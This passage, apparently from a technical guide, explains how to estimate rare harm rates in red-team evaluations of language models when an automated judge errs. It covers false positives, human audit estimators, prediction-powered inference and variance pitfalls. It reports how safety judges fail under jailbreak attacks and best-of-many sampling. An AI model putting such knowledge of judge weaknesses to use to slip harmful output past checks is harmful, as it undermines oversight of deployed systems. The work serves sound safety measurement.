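Let g(x) be 1 if the judge flags trial x and 0 otherwise. The importance sampling identity holds for any quantity that the team can measure on a trial, so replacing h(x) with g(x) gives an unbiased estimate of the flagged rate, the probability that the judge flags a trial from the target distribution. The proposal must now cover every trial that the judge might flag, including harmless ones.

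Every flagged output is either harmful or harmless. The judge flags harmful outputs at its true-positive rate and harmless ones at its false-positive rate, so

flagged rate = true-positive rate × harm rate + false-positive rate × (1 − harm rate)

This relation is exact if both error rates are averages under the target distribution. It comes from medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) cites a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

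Suppose the judge in the running example has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. The flagged rate for cyber help is then

0.9 × 0.00051 + 0.01 × 0.99949 = 0.01045

which is about 20 times the harm rate. In 100,000 trials, the judge flags 46 of the 51 harmful outputs and 999 of the 99,949 harmless ones, so only 4% of its flags are correct. With a million prompts drawn directly from the target distribution, the 95% interval would run from about 1.03% to 1.07%, nowhere near the true 0.05%.

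Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness for rare harms, because it mostly reflects how the judge handles harmless outputs. This judge classifies 99% of outputs correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% correctly.

False positives affect the estimate much more than missed harms do. If the true-positive rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the flagged rate would drop by only 2%. Keeping false flags below a tenth of the harm rate would require the judge to wrongly flag no more than 1 in 20,000 harmless outputs. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a weighted daily sample of what users see. If 0.1% of views involve a violation, a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the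 estimate. They therefore tune their judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives.

Published false-positive rates are far above 1 in 20,000. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on conversations between people and AI companions and found rates from 3% to 90%, including 26% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Claude Opus 4.6. Everyday conversations may be easier to judge than benchmark conversations, but even the lowest of these rates is 600 times too high for the running example.

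A developer can use the flagged rate to tell whether a new model is safer than the old one if the judge's error rates stay the same. But if the new model's style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1.00% to 1.05%, the flagged rate increases by as much as it would if the harm rate had more than doubled.

### When misses matter more

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For the judge in the example, false positives and false negatives cancel at a harm rate of 9.1%. Above that, as in tests of a successful attack, the flagged rate is lower than the true rate.

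A judge that misses most problems can make the estimated rate much lower than the true one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that checked AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of their defects. If the defect rate measured with such a judge is 10%, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates.

A report of no flags is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show what fraction of harmful outputs the judge catches. After 3,000 direct draws without a flag, the 95% upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.10%. The limit on the harm rate is then 0.5% if the judge catches one harmful output in five, and 5% if it catches one in fifty.

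### Why false flags on ordinary prompts matter most

With 3,000 prompts split equally among the four strata, the judge in the example flags about 34 outputs that give cyber help and 30 that don't. Someone who reads the flagged outputs will find more than half are harmful and may conclude that the judge is good enough.

About 7.5 of the false flags fall on ordinary prompts, where each one counts as much as 97 flags in a special stratum. Correct flags therefore make up only 4% of the weighted total.

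Direct sampling would give the same average of 0.01045, so the weights don't create the bias. But they do make the estimate noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.0035 under equal strata and 0.0019 under direct sampling. The equal-strata design suits real harm, which comes mostly from the special strata, but most false flags come from ordinary prompts. If the team applied the square-root-of-risk rule to the probability of a flag instead of the probability of harm, it would take about 96% of its prompts from the ordinary stratum, almost as many as under direct sampling.

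Skipping ordinary prompts would lower the estimate to 0.00075, which is much closer to the truth, but only by coincidence. The team would be discarding most of the false flags along with any real harm from ordinary prompts.

The false-positive rate probably varies by stratum, since a careful answer about hacking is easier to mistake for harm than a recipe is. Suppose it is 0.1% for ordinary prompts and 5% for special ones. The judge would then flag 3.8% of the harmless outputs in the equal-strata sample but only 0.24% under the target distribution, and the formula requires the second figure. Dobi and colleagues warn that if errors are more common on high-risk content, error rates estimated from a validation set without the sampling weights will be wrong.

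They also note that false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless content. Most are close to the policy's limit, so an inflated rate still tracks content that users may dislike. Such a rate is useful for spotting trends, but a developer with a release threshold needs the rate of outputs that meet its stated criterion.

### How judge errors distort comparisons

One set of importance weights serves every harm, but each harm has its own judge errors. This invented example uses the version in which data leaks are ten times rarer than the other harms:

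| Harm | True rate per 100,000 | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flagged rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber help | 51 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 146 |
| Self-harm | 51 | 0.6 | 0.02% | 51 |
| Data leaks | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5% | 505 |

The judge's errors make the rarest harm appear to be by far the most common. The estimated self-harm rate is correct only because the judge's misses and false flags happen to cancel.

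Real judges vary this much. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the human annotator labelled 48 of 1,040 responses, or 4.6%, as harmful. Their counts of misses and false alarms give these error rates for five of the eight evaluators:

| Evaluator | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
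| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, harm scale, no stated criteria | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

GPT-4o with a harm scale flagged as many responses as the human did because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancelled out, but a third of its flags were wrong. With the same error rates and the running example's harm rate, it would flag 1.6% of outputs, which is 32 times the true rate. These error rates are rough because they rest on 48 harmful responses and one annotator, and they might be quite different for ordinary traffic.

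OpenAI Moderation, which has no misinformation category, missed 35 harmful responses, and 23 of them answered requests for misinformation. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful responses from Llama-3, and 14 of those were also misinformation. A team using either judge to compare misinformation with other harms would seriously underestimate the misinformation rate.

Attacks can also change a judge's errors. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety judges with reference labels on responses to original and transformed Chinese safety questions. The transformation increased disagreement in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and harm category. One judge disagreed with the reference labels on 59% to 80% of responses to the transformed questions, depending on the category. Another model helped produce the reference labels, and experts checked only samples of them, so mistakes in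 the labels may explain some of the disagreement.

A single model can be too lenient about one harm and too strict about another. In one policy area at Pinterest, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 percentage points lower than a human reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower. In a second area, its recall was 4 points lower and its false-positive rate was 2.1 points higher. The model's instructions probably explain part of the difference, since the team had tuned them to avoid false positives only in the first area.

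The same problem affects comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harm half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16, which gives a flagged rate of 0.46. For the second, rates of 0.90 and 0.30 give a flagged rate of 0.60. The second model looks less safe, although the harm rate and the judge's accuracy are the same for both.

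In another cited study, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models by an attack's success rate. The measured rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

These discrepancies don't show which judge was right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a clearer case, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judge models rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them. They were grading correctness, not harm, but the same formula applies.

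### Selecting outputs with the judge

Some red teams generate many outputs for each request and keep the one that the judge scores highest, or stop at the first flag. Both methods select for the judge's mistakes as well as for real harm. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently each time, there is a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless outputs.

Suppose a request leads to harm once in 1,000 tries. In 100 tries, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one output is harmful, but a 67% chance that the judge in the running example flags at least one. A team that reports the flagged figure overstates the best-of-many rate by a factor of about seven. If the judge's mistakes depend mainly on the request rather than the wording of each output, repeated tries add fewer false flags.

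Using a second model to choose the output may not help if the two models make the same mistakes. In the comparison of 392 responses per prompt described earlier, the scoring model that chose the response had the same kind of training as the judge. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, using the scoring model instead of the judge to choose the response reduced the success rate only modestly.

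*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows how much the judge matters when each request is sampled many times. Biroli attacked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and drew 10,000 responses to each of 400 harmful requests. Granite Guardian judged at least 90 responses to every request harmful, while the HarmBench classifier found no harmful responses to 5 of the requests. For 39 requests, the two judges never agreed that a response was harmful.

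Biroli then labelled 500 of the responses by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. For the 20 requests that Granite flagged least often, he checked a sample of 97 responses that only Granite had flagged and found that 2 were harmful. Granite was wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the responses to these requests, so in 10,000 tries it was practically certain to flag at least one, even if the model never gave harmful help.

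### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger audit of judges under attack. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set and sent them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They used plain repeated requests and four attacks that were more elaborate, then compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels. They made 2,370 of these labels themselves and paid outside labellers for the rest. They checked 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

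To compare the judges, they selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and many judges did little better than that. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for the largest Gemma model. Accuracy also varied between attacks, and no attack was hardest to judge for every model.

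Changing the score at which a judge flags an output would not have solved the problem. The researchers tested this using the area under the curve, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one. For the judge JailJudge on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, this probability ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

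These figures describe the judges' performance only on outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged, because the researchers labelled only those outputs to save on labelling. This removed the obvious refusals, which most judges get right. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs, and half of these mistakes are the same. Among the harmless outputs that the first judge flagged, the second has a false-positive rate of 50%, although its overall rate is 1%. Putting the audit's error rates into the flagged-rate formula would therefore be a mistake.

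The results of Wan and colleagues fit this explanation. They didn't filter their outputs, and their eight evaluators were right 92% to 98% of the time. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, most of which they judged harmless.

The coin-flip audit can still show how often StrongREJECT's flags were correct, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. It also calls the dataset relatively balanced, which is wrong in either case. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs fell as the human harm score rose. If so, nearly four in five flags were false. The introduction gives the number of labels as 6,442 instead of 6,642, and the judges' average accuracy appears as 57% in one place and 53% in another. It would be safer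 to recompute these numbers from the published data before using them.

The researchers also multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged outputs that humans considered harmful. In one comparison, an attack that keeps the most harmful-looking of many outputs fell from the highest success rate to the lowest. This adjustment cannot raise a rate, because it ignores harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

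Combining judges may not help much either, because voting removes mistakes that the judges make independently but not those they share. When three of the four judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was usually wrong too, with an accuracy of only 17% in one case. However, at Pinterest, a majority vote of three language models did improve on typical single models.

### Harm that no judge flagged

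Unlike the coin-flip audit, Biroli's audit included responses that the judges had passed. Only 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. Of the 96 labelled responses that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. Each of the 96 represents about 40,000 of the 3.8 million responses that neither judge flagged, so the judges missed an estimated 119,000 harmful responses, four times as many as they caught between them.

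On these figures, about 3.7% of all 4 million responses were harmful. Granite's flagged rate of 4.4% is close to this, even though most of its flags were false, because it also missed most of the harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier's flags were much more reliable, but its flagged rate of 0.3% is about 13 times too low.

The 3.7% estimate is very uncertain. Allowing for chance in the sample of unflagged responses gives a range of about 2% to 9%. If Biroli had judged one of the three responses harmless, the estimate would have been 2.7%.

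## Correcting the judge with a random human audit

Biroli's estimate that 3.7% of responses were harmful came from reading a random sample of each group of responses and letting each sampled response represent others in its group. The estimate therefore did not depend on either judge being right. A red team can add the same step to its weighted sample so that the judge's errors no longer bias the harm rates. This requires human labels, and the estimate's precision depends heavily on which outputs people read.

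### The audit estimator

After the judge has given a verdict g on every output, the team selects some outputs for an audit, in which people label them. Each output has an audit probability π, which the team sets beforehand and records. Let h be the human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and let A be 1 if the output is in the audit and 0 otherwise. For each harm,

estimate = average of w × g + average of w × (A/π) × (h − g)

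where w is the importance weight and both averages run over all the outputs. The first average estimates the flagged rate. The second corrects it with the human-minus-judge differences from the audit. An output with one chance in ten of selection counts ten times, because it stands for nine others that nobody read.

For any given output, A averages π over repetitions of the selection, so A/π averages 1 and the correction averages w × (h − g). Adding w × g cancels the judge's verdict and leaves w × h, which averages to the harm rate by the importance sampling identity. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the rate that human labels would give, at any sample size, even if the judge's verdicts are random.

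The proof requires a known, positive audit probability for every output on which people and the judge might disagree, which in practice means every output. The probability can depend on the verdict, the stratum or earlier labels, for the same reason that a proposal can. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimator and allows the audit probabilities to change with past data. A wrongly recorded probability causes bias. For example, if reviewers skip outputs in languages they can't read, those outputs have an audit probability of zero, even if the team assigned them a positive one.

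### Auditing the running example

With 3,000 prompts and equal strata, the judge in the running example (true-positive rate 0.9, false-positive rate 0.01) flags about 63 outputs for cyber help, of which about 34 are harmful. Having people check only those 63 and trusting the judge on the rest saves labels but biases the estimate. The check removes the false flags but leaves out every harmful output that the judge missed, so the estimate averages 0.9 × 0.00051 = 0.00046, 10% too low.

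*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a similar procedure with models instead of people. A fast scorer rated each response during the attack, and a panel of five judge models re-examined only the candidate successes. An attempt counted as a success if at least four of the five judges rated the response as harmful. This procedure guards well against false positives, but it can't catch harm that the fast scorer missed.

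To remove the bias, the team also audits a random tenth of the unflagged outputs. This adds about 294 labels, for a total of about 357 instead of 3,000. Suppose people confirm 34 flagged outputs in the hacking stratum and find one harmful output there that the judge missed. The estimate is then

(34 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.04/0.1) / 3,000 = 0.00059

Without the missed output it would be 0.00045. The average over many repetitions is 0.00051, the true rate.

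The relative standard error rises from 27% with 3,000 labels to 37% with 357. The judge misses about four harmful outputs in a typical sample. In about 69% of repetitions, the audit finds none of the missed outputs, and the estimates from those runs are about 10% too low on average.

For this judge, checking only the flagged outputs would give a smaller total error. A 10% bias and a 26% standard error combine to a root-mean-square error of about 28%. But the team can't know the bias is only 10% without checking unflagged outputs. If the judge caught only one harmful output in five, the flagged-only estimate would be 80% too low. The audited estimate would still be unbiased, though its relative standard error would be 78%.

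### One label sheet for every harm

The team can record the audit in one sheet, with a row for each audited output. Each row holds the output's importance weight and audit probability, along with the judge's verdict and the human label for each harm. An output's weight and audit probability are the same for every harm, so the team can use the same formula for each rate, changing only the verdict and label columns. For the first average, the team also needs the judge's verdicts on the unaudited outputs.

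For three harms, the team audits every output that the judge flags for at least one of them, plus a tenth of the rest. If the judge has the same error rates for each harm and makes its mistakes independently, the team reads about 470 outputs, compared with about 1,070 for three separate audits. Each estimated rate still has a relative standard error of about 37%.

Reviewers have to label every harm in a row, not only the one the judge flagged. Suppose the judge often mislabels data leaks as cyber help. A reviewer who checks only for cyber help will reject the flag, and the leak will never be counted in the leak estimate. If someone defines a new harm later, reviewers can relabel the same rows for it, and the team can set g to zero throughout. The new estimate will be unbiased but probably noisy, because the judge wasn't set up to detect that harm.

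### The audit as prediction-powered inference

Rearranging the formula shows that the audit estimator is a control variate with a coefficient of 1:

estimate = average of w(A/π)h − [average of w(A/π)g − average of wg]

The control variate is the judge's verdict on the audited outputs, and the "known" average is the average verdict over the whole sample. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name from a 2023 paper. In the basic form, people label a plain random subset of the outputs. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the verdicts by a coefficient λ that minimises the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

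With a plain random subset, the best λ and plentiful judge verdicts, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the labels and the verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* measured savings of up to 12.2% with off-the-shelf judges and up to 24.8% with a judge fine-tuned on human labels for other models. The fine-tuned judge saved only 12.6% on a smaller benchmark. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the same rule for comparing translation systems and points out that even a metric negatively correlated with human judgement saves labels, since λ can be negative.

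For rare harms, the savings from a plain random subset almost vanish. The squared correlation for the judge in the running example is 0.039 under direct sampling and 0.001 with equal strata, because most of the variation in its verdicts comes from false flags. The choice of outputs to label matters far more, as this comparison for cyber help shows:

| Outputs that people label | Use of the judge | Labels | Relative standard error |
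|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 3,000 | 27% |
| Random 12% | None | 357 | 79% |
| Random 12% | Verdicts with λ = 1 | 357 | 1,900% |
| Random 12% | Chance of harm given the verdict and stratum | 357 | 69% |
| All flagged and a tenth of the others | Chooses what people read | 357 | 37% |

The 1,900% figure comes from false flags on ordinary prompts. Each false flag adds 0.0013 to the judge's average, which is 2.5 times the true rate. A random audit checks only about one in eight of them. Replacing the judge's verdicts with probabilities of harm solves most of the problem, because a flagged output from the ordinary stratum has a 0.09% chance of being harmful, while one from the hacking stratum has an 83% chance. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) also reports that keeping a judge's full probabilities, rather than only its most likely label, can affect the efficiency of human-assisted estimates.

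In the last row, the verdicts drop out of the estimate. Flagged outputs have an audit probability of 1, so the human label replaces the verdict, and g is zero for all the others. The judge only determines which outputs people read, but this saves most of the labels, because without the judge the team would need about 1,580 random labels for the same precision. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), on models that label online conversations, similarly recommends letting the model guide which comments people label and basing the conclusions on the human labels.

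### How often to audit

Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the best audit rate when every output has the same audit probability:

audit rate = √[(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × D / (V − D)]

Here D is the average squared difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts, and V is the variance of the human labels. Suppose half of all outputs are harmful, the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and a human label costs 100 times as much as a verdict. Then V is 0.25 and D is 0.1, so the best audit rate is about 8%. For the same precision, this design needs about half the budget of having humans label every output.

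If D is almost as large as V, or larger, the formula no longer applies and the best design is to label everything. For rare harms, D is usually much larger than V. It is about 20 times as large with direct sampling in the running example.

When the audit probability can vary between outputs, it should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference, capped at 1. Under direct sampling, 96% of flagged outputs are false positives, and about one in 19,000 unflagged outputs is a missed harm. Flagged outputs should therefore be about 136 times as likely to be audited as unflagged ones.

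With importance weights, the team multiplies the square root by w. For three harms and equal strata, unflagged outputs from ordinary prompts should then be about 2.3 times as likely to be audited as those from special prompts. In the 357-label design, these unequal probabilities lower the relative standard error for cyber help only from 37.4% to 35.8%, so auditing a uniform tenth is reasonable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rules on the win rate of GPT-4 against Claude 2.1, with a small model as the judge and the majority vote of ten verdicts from a larger model in place of human labels. For a typical error of 0.05, varying the audit probability required only about 40% of the budget needed to label everything. The settings for that test came from comparisons of other models, and the gain was smaller when the team had to use 200 labels to find them. In a question-answering test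 with real human labels, varying the probability was only slightly better than a fixed rate.

They combine those 200 labels with the later estimate by weighting each part by one over its estimated variance, and describe the result as unbiased. That is a good approximation for win rates near 50%, but for rare harms the weighting biases the estimate downward, just as it does when combining adaptive rounds.

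### Correcting with error rates

The older approach is to measure the judge's error rates and solve the flagged-rate formula for the harm rate:

harm rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With the exact values from the running example, this gives (0.01045 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.00051. But if the team assumes a false-positive rate of 0.009 instead of 0.010, the result is 0.00163, about three times the true rate. If it assumes 0.011, the result is negative. The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either causes a large relative error in the difference.

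To match the audit's relative error of 37%, the team would need human labels on about 340,000 harmless outputs, even if it knew the flagged rate and the true-positive rate exactly. With 3,000 prompts and equal strata, the flagged rate is so noisy that the corrected estimate would have an error of about 780% even if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly. The audit needs far fewer labels because people remove each false flag individually, so nobody has to estimate how many there are.

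Error-rate correction lets a team reuse old labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction still works when harm becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. PPI with old labels generally fails when the harm rate changes. If half the outputs in an old labelled set were harmful, the average human-minus-judge difference there would be 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.045. Adding this to the current flagged rate would give 0.055, more than 100 times the true rate. A new audit avoids this problem because its labels come from the sample under test.

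### Why error rates don't carry over to attacks

A false-positive rate is an average over a particular mix of harmless outputs, and that mix changes when the model is attacked. Harmless answers to attacks include partial refusals, vague instructions and fiction, which are easier to mistake for harm than ordinary answers.

In the earlier example, the judge's false-positive rate is 0.1% for ordinary prompts and 5% for special ones, and it flags 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25% of outputs in the hacking stratum. Correcting this figure with the ordinary false-positive rate gives an estimated harm rate of 10.2%, about twice the true 5%.

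*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a human audit of 1,200 responses from 15 models, weighted to account for the size of each stratum. The judge was right 88% of the time overall, slightly below the 90% the researchers had predicted. But for the twelve main models, only 58% of its positive verdicts were correct on one set of adversarial prompts and 60% on another.

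Using the same pair of error rates for every attack also can't repair a ranking that the judge has distorted, a risk that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. The corrected rate is then an increasing linear function of the flagged rate, so the attacks stay in the same order.

Updating the model causes a similar problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that correcting a new version with the old version's error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate when their harm rates are close. Suppose both versions are equally harmful, but the judge flags the new one 4 percentage points more often because of its style. If the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was 0.5 on the old version, the correction divides the false 4-point difference by 0.5, which doubles it to 8 points.

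Fiedler's biology comparison is an extreme case. Both judges' raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen, when it was really 4.8 points ahead. Correcting both models with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points. With separate error rates, the intervals were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ with labels for each model's own answers correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting each judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate for every model, with an interval, as a warning of such failures.

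A team can test whether an old calibration still holds. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, fit a function that converts judge scores into expected labels. For each new system, they then label a small sample and check whether the average difference between the labels and the converted scores is zero. In their test on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels, the calibration passed for every new system except a deliberately unhelpful one, where the average difference was −0.31. The usual confidence intervals from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, while intervals that accounted for calibration error contained it about 95% of the time.

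A small sample can detect a difference of that size, but not the smaller differences that matter for rare harms. With 300 harmless outputs, an estimated false-positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. In the running example, an error of only 0.1 points was enough to triple the estimated harm rate.

### How the two approaches compare in practice

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be when labels and verdicts are both yes or no. These results assume that people label a random subset of the outputs, chosen without regard to the verdicts.

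The researchers also ran simulations with 2,000 outputs, judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time, and labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the outputs. The intervals for all the corrected estimates contained the true rate at least about as often as they should. With the weakest judge, error-rate correction gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 labels, it was also considerably biased.

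For a test on real data, they used three sets of 414 to 494 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. They treated a random 10% as labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times, aiming for 90% coverage, which means that 90% of intervals contain the true win rate:

| Method | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | As low as 0% | Too narrow to be valid |
| Error-rate correction | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
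| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.76 wide gives little information. Even PPI++ may not have been worth using here, because the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide by the standard formula.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* obtained better results with error-rate correction on other Chatbot Arena data. Its 95% intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges it examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

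Small calibration sets are a problem for both approaches. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), error-rate correction changed the difference between two conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, while the main rater's labels gave 0.070. With 48 calibration items per condition, the interval included zero, and the researchers concluded that the correction couldn't support a headline result. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15. For rare harms, the number of labeled outputs that are harmful matters more than the total number labeled. In the running example, a random sample of 500 labeled outputs from the target distribution would contain no cyber help 78% of the time.

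A judge may also save fewer labels when comparing two versions of a model, because labelling both versions on the same tasks already cancels much of the variation that the judge could have explained. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* derives a rule for this case, assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. The rule multiplies the gain for a single rate by (1 − r)/(1 − e), where r is the correlation between the two versions' results and e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If r is 0.7 and e is 0.4, the multiplier is 0.5. A judge that halves the labels needed for one rate (a gain of 2) would then save none in the comparison (a gain of 1).

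### Using several judges

A team may have a choice of judges at different prices. One option is a cascade, in which each judge corrects a cheaper one:

estimate = average cheap verdict on all outputs + average of (strong − cheap) on a random subset + average of (human − strong) on a smaller random subset

Each judge's average cancels out, leaving the human-labelled rate. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many outputs each combination of judges should assess, given the judges' prices and the correlations between their scores. The cascade is one possible result.

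Their experiments started with 250 labelled items. To estimate win rates on Chatbot Arena, the method used the cheaper judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for small budgets and both Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro for large ones. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts were no more closely correlated with the human labels than Flash's. In another test, one judge checked mathematical proofs after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made its verdicts more accurate but did not generally make them less biased, so they still needed correcting.

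The method is unbiased if the correlations come from separate data. Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated them by reusing the 250 labels, which adds a small bias. In one experiment with large budgets, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

These designs assign judges without using the verdicts, so they share a plain random audit's weakness on rare harms. A red team could instead send the strong judge every output that the cheap judge flags and a random tenth of the others. People would then read everything that the strong judge flags and a random tenth of what it passes. An output's audit probability is the product of its probabilities at each stage. An output that both judges pass has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it counts 100 times if it is harmful. The estimate remains unbiased, but one such output from the hacking stratum would add 0.0013 to it, more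 than twice the true rate.

### Errors in the human labels

The audit removes the judge's bias relative to the human labels, but errors in those labels remain in the estimate. Suppose reviewers catch every harmful output but wrongly label 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. If the true rate of cyber help is 0.0005, the estimate then averages 0.0015.

The audit weights magnify individual mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly labels an unflagged output from an ordinary prompt as harmful, this adds 3.88/(0.1 × 3,000) = 0.013 to the estimated rate, about 25 times the true rate. The audit includes about 74 such outputs, so an error rate of 0.1% gives a 7% chance of at least one such mistake. A second reviewer could check every harmful label on an unflagged output, which would add very little work. The team should adopt this rule before seeing any results and apply it to every such label, not only those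 that make the rate look too high.

People make more mistakes than this on difficult tasks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 annotations in which crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in machine-written text. It judged only 45.3% of them correct, about the same share as for language models.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about the criterion itself. In the audit of 1,200 responses described above, two of the researchers labelled the responses independently and disagreed on 227 of them. They settled each case together before comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. If a team can't settle such cases, it can assign each output to a randomly chosen reviewer. The estimate is then unbiased for the average rate across reviewers, which is well defined even when their standards differ.

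Those two researchers also labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers who can see a flag may tend to agree with it. If they agreed with every verdict, all the human-minus-judge differences would be zero and the audited estimate would equal the flagged rate, which is 20 times the true rate in the running example.

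## Checking the weights and reporting the rates

After labeling the samples, the team has to say how far each estimated rate could be from the true rate. The standard error calculated from the sample is often a poor guide. In the running example with equal strata, most of the variance in the estimated rate of cyber help comes from hits on ordinary prompts, but more than 99% of runs contain no such hits.

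### Variance that a typical run does not reveal

Ordinary prompts account for 2% of the rate of cyber help but 65% of the variance of its estimate. The variance depends on the square of the weight, and a hit from an ordinary prompt has 97 times the weight of one from a hacking prompt.

A run with 38 hits, all from hacking prompts, gives a standard error of 0.00008, while the true standard deviation over repeated runs is 0.00014. If one of those hits came from an ordinary prompt instead, the standard error would be 0.0013. The variance estimate is too low in nearly every run, but it is unbiased because a few very large values bring its average up to the true variance.

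Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a small estimated variance does not prove convergence. For any tolerance, they find a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however many samples the estimate needs to converge. That size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly as a principle. In a more practical example, they used tosses of a fair coin to estimate a known average for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with 100 tosses per draw. The estimated standard deviation was fairly small from the start, so the estimate appeared to have converged before it had.

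According to Choi and Glynn (2025) in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, a poorly designed test in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event within the event of interest until the sample is large enough. Here the smaller event is cyber help in response to hacking prompts. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), on testing safety-critical systems, describes the same pattern, in which the estimate settles on a value that is too low, with a small apparent error, even though the method is unbiased.

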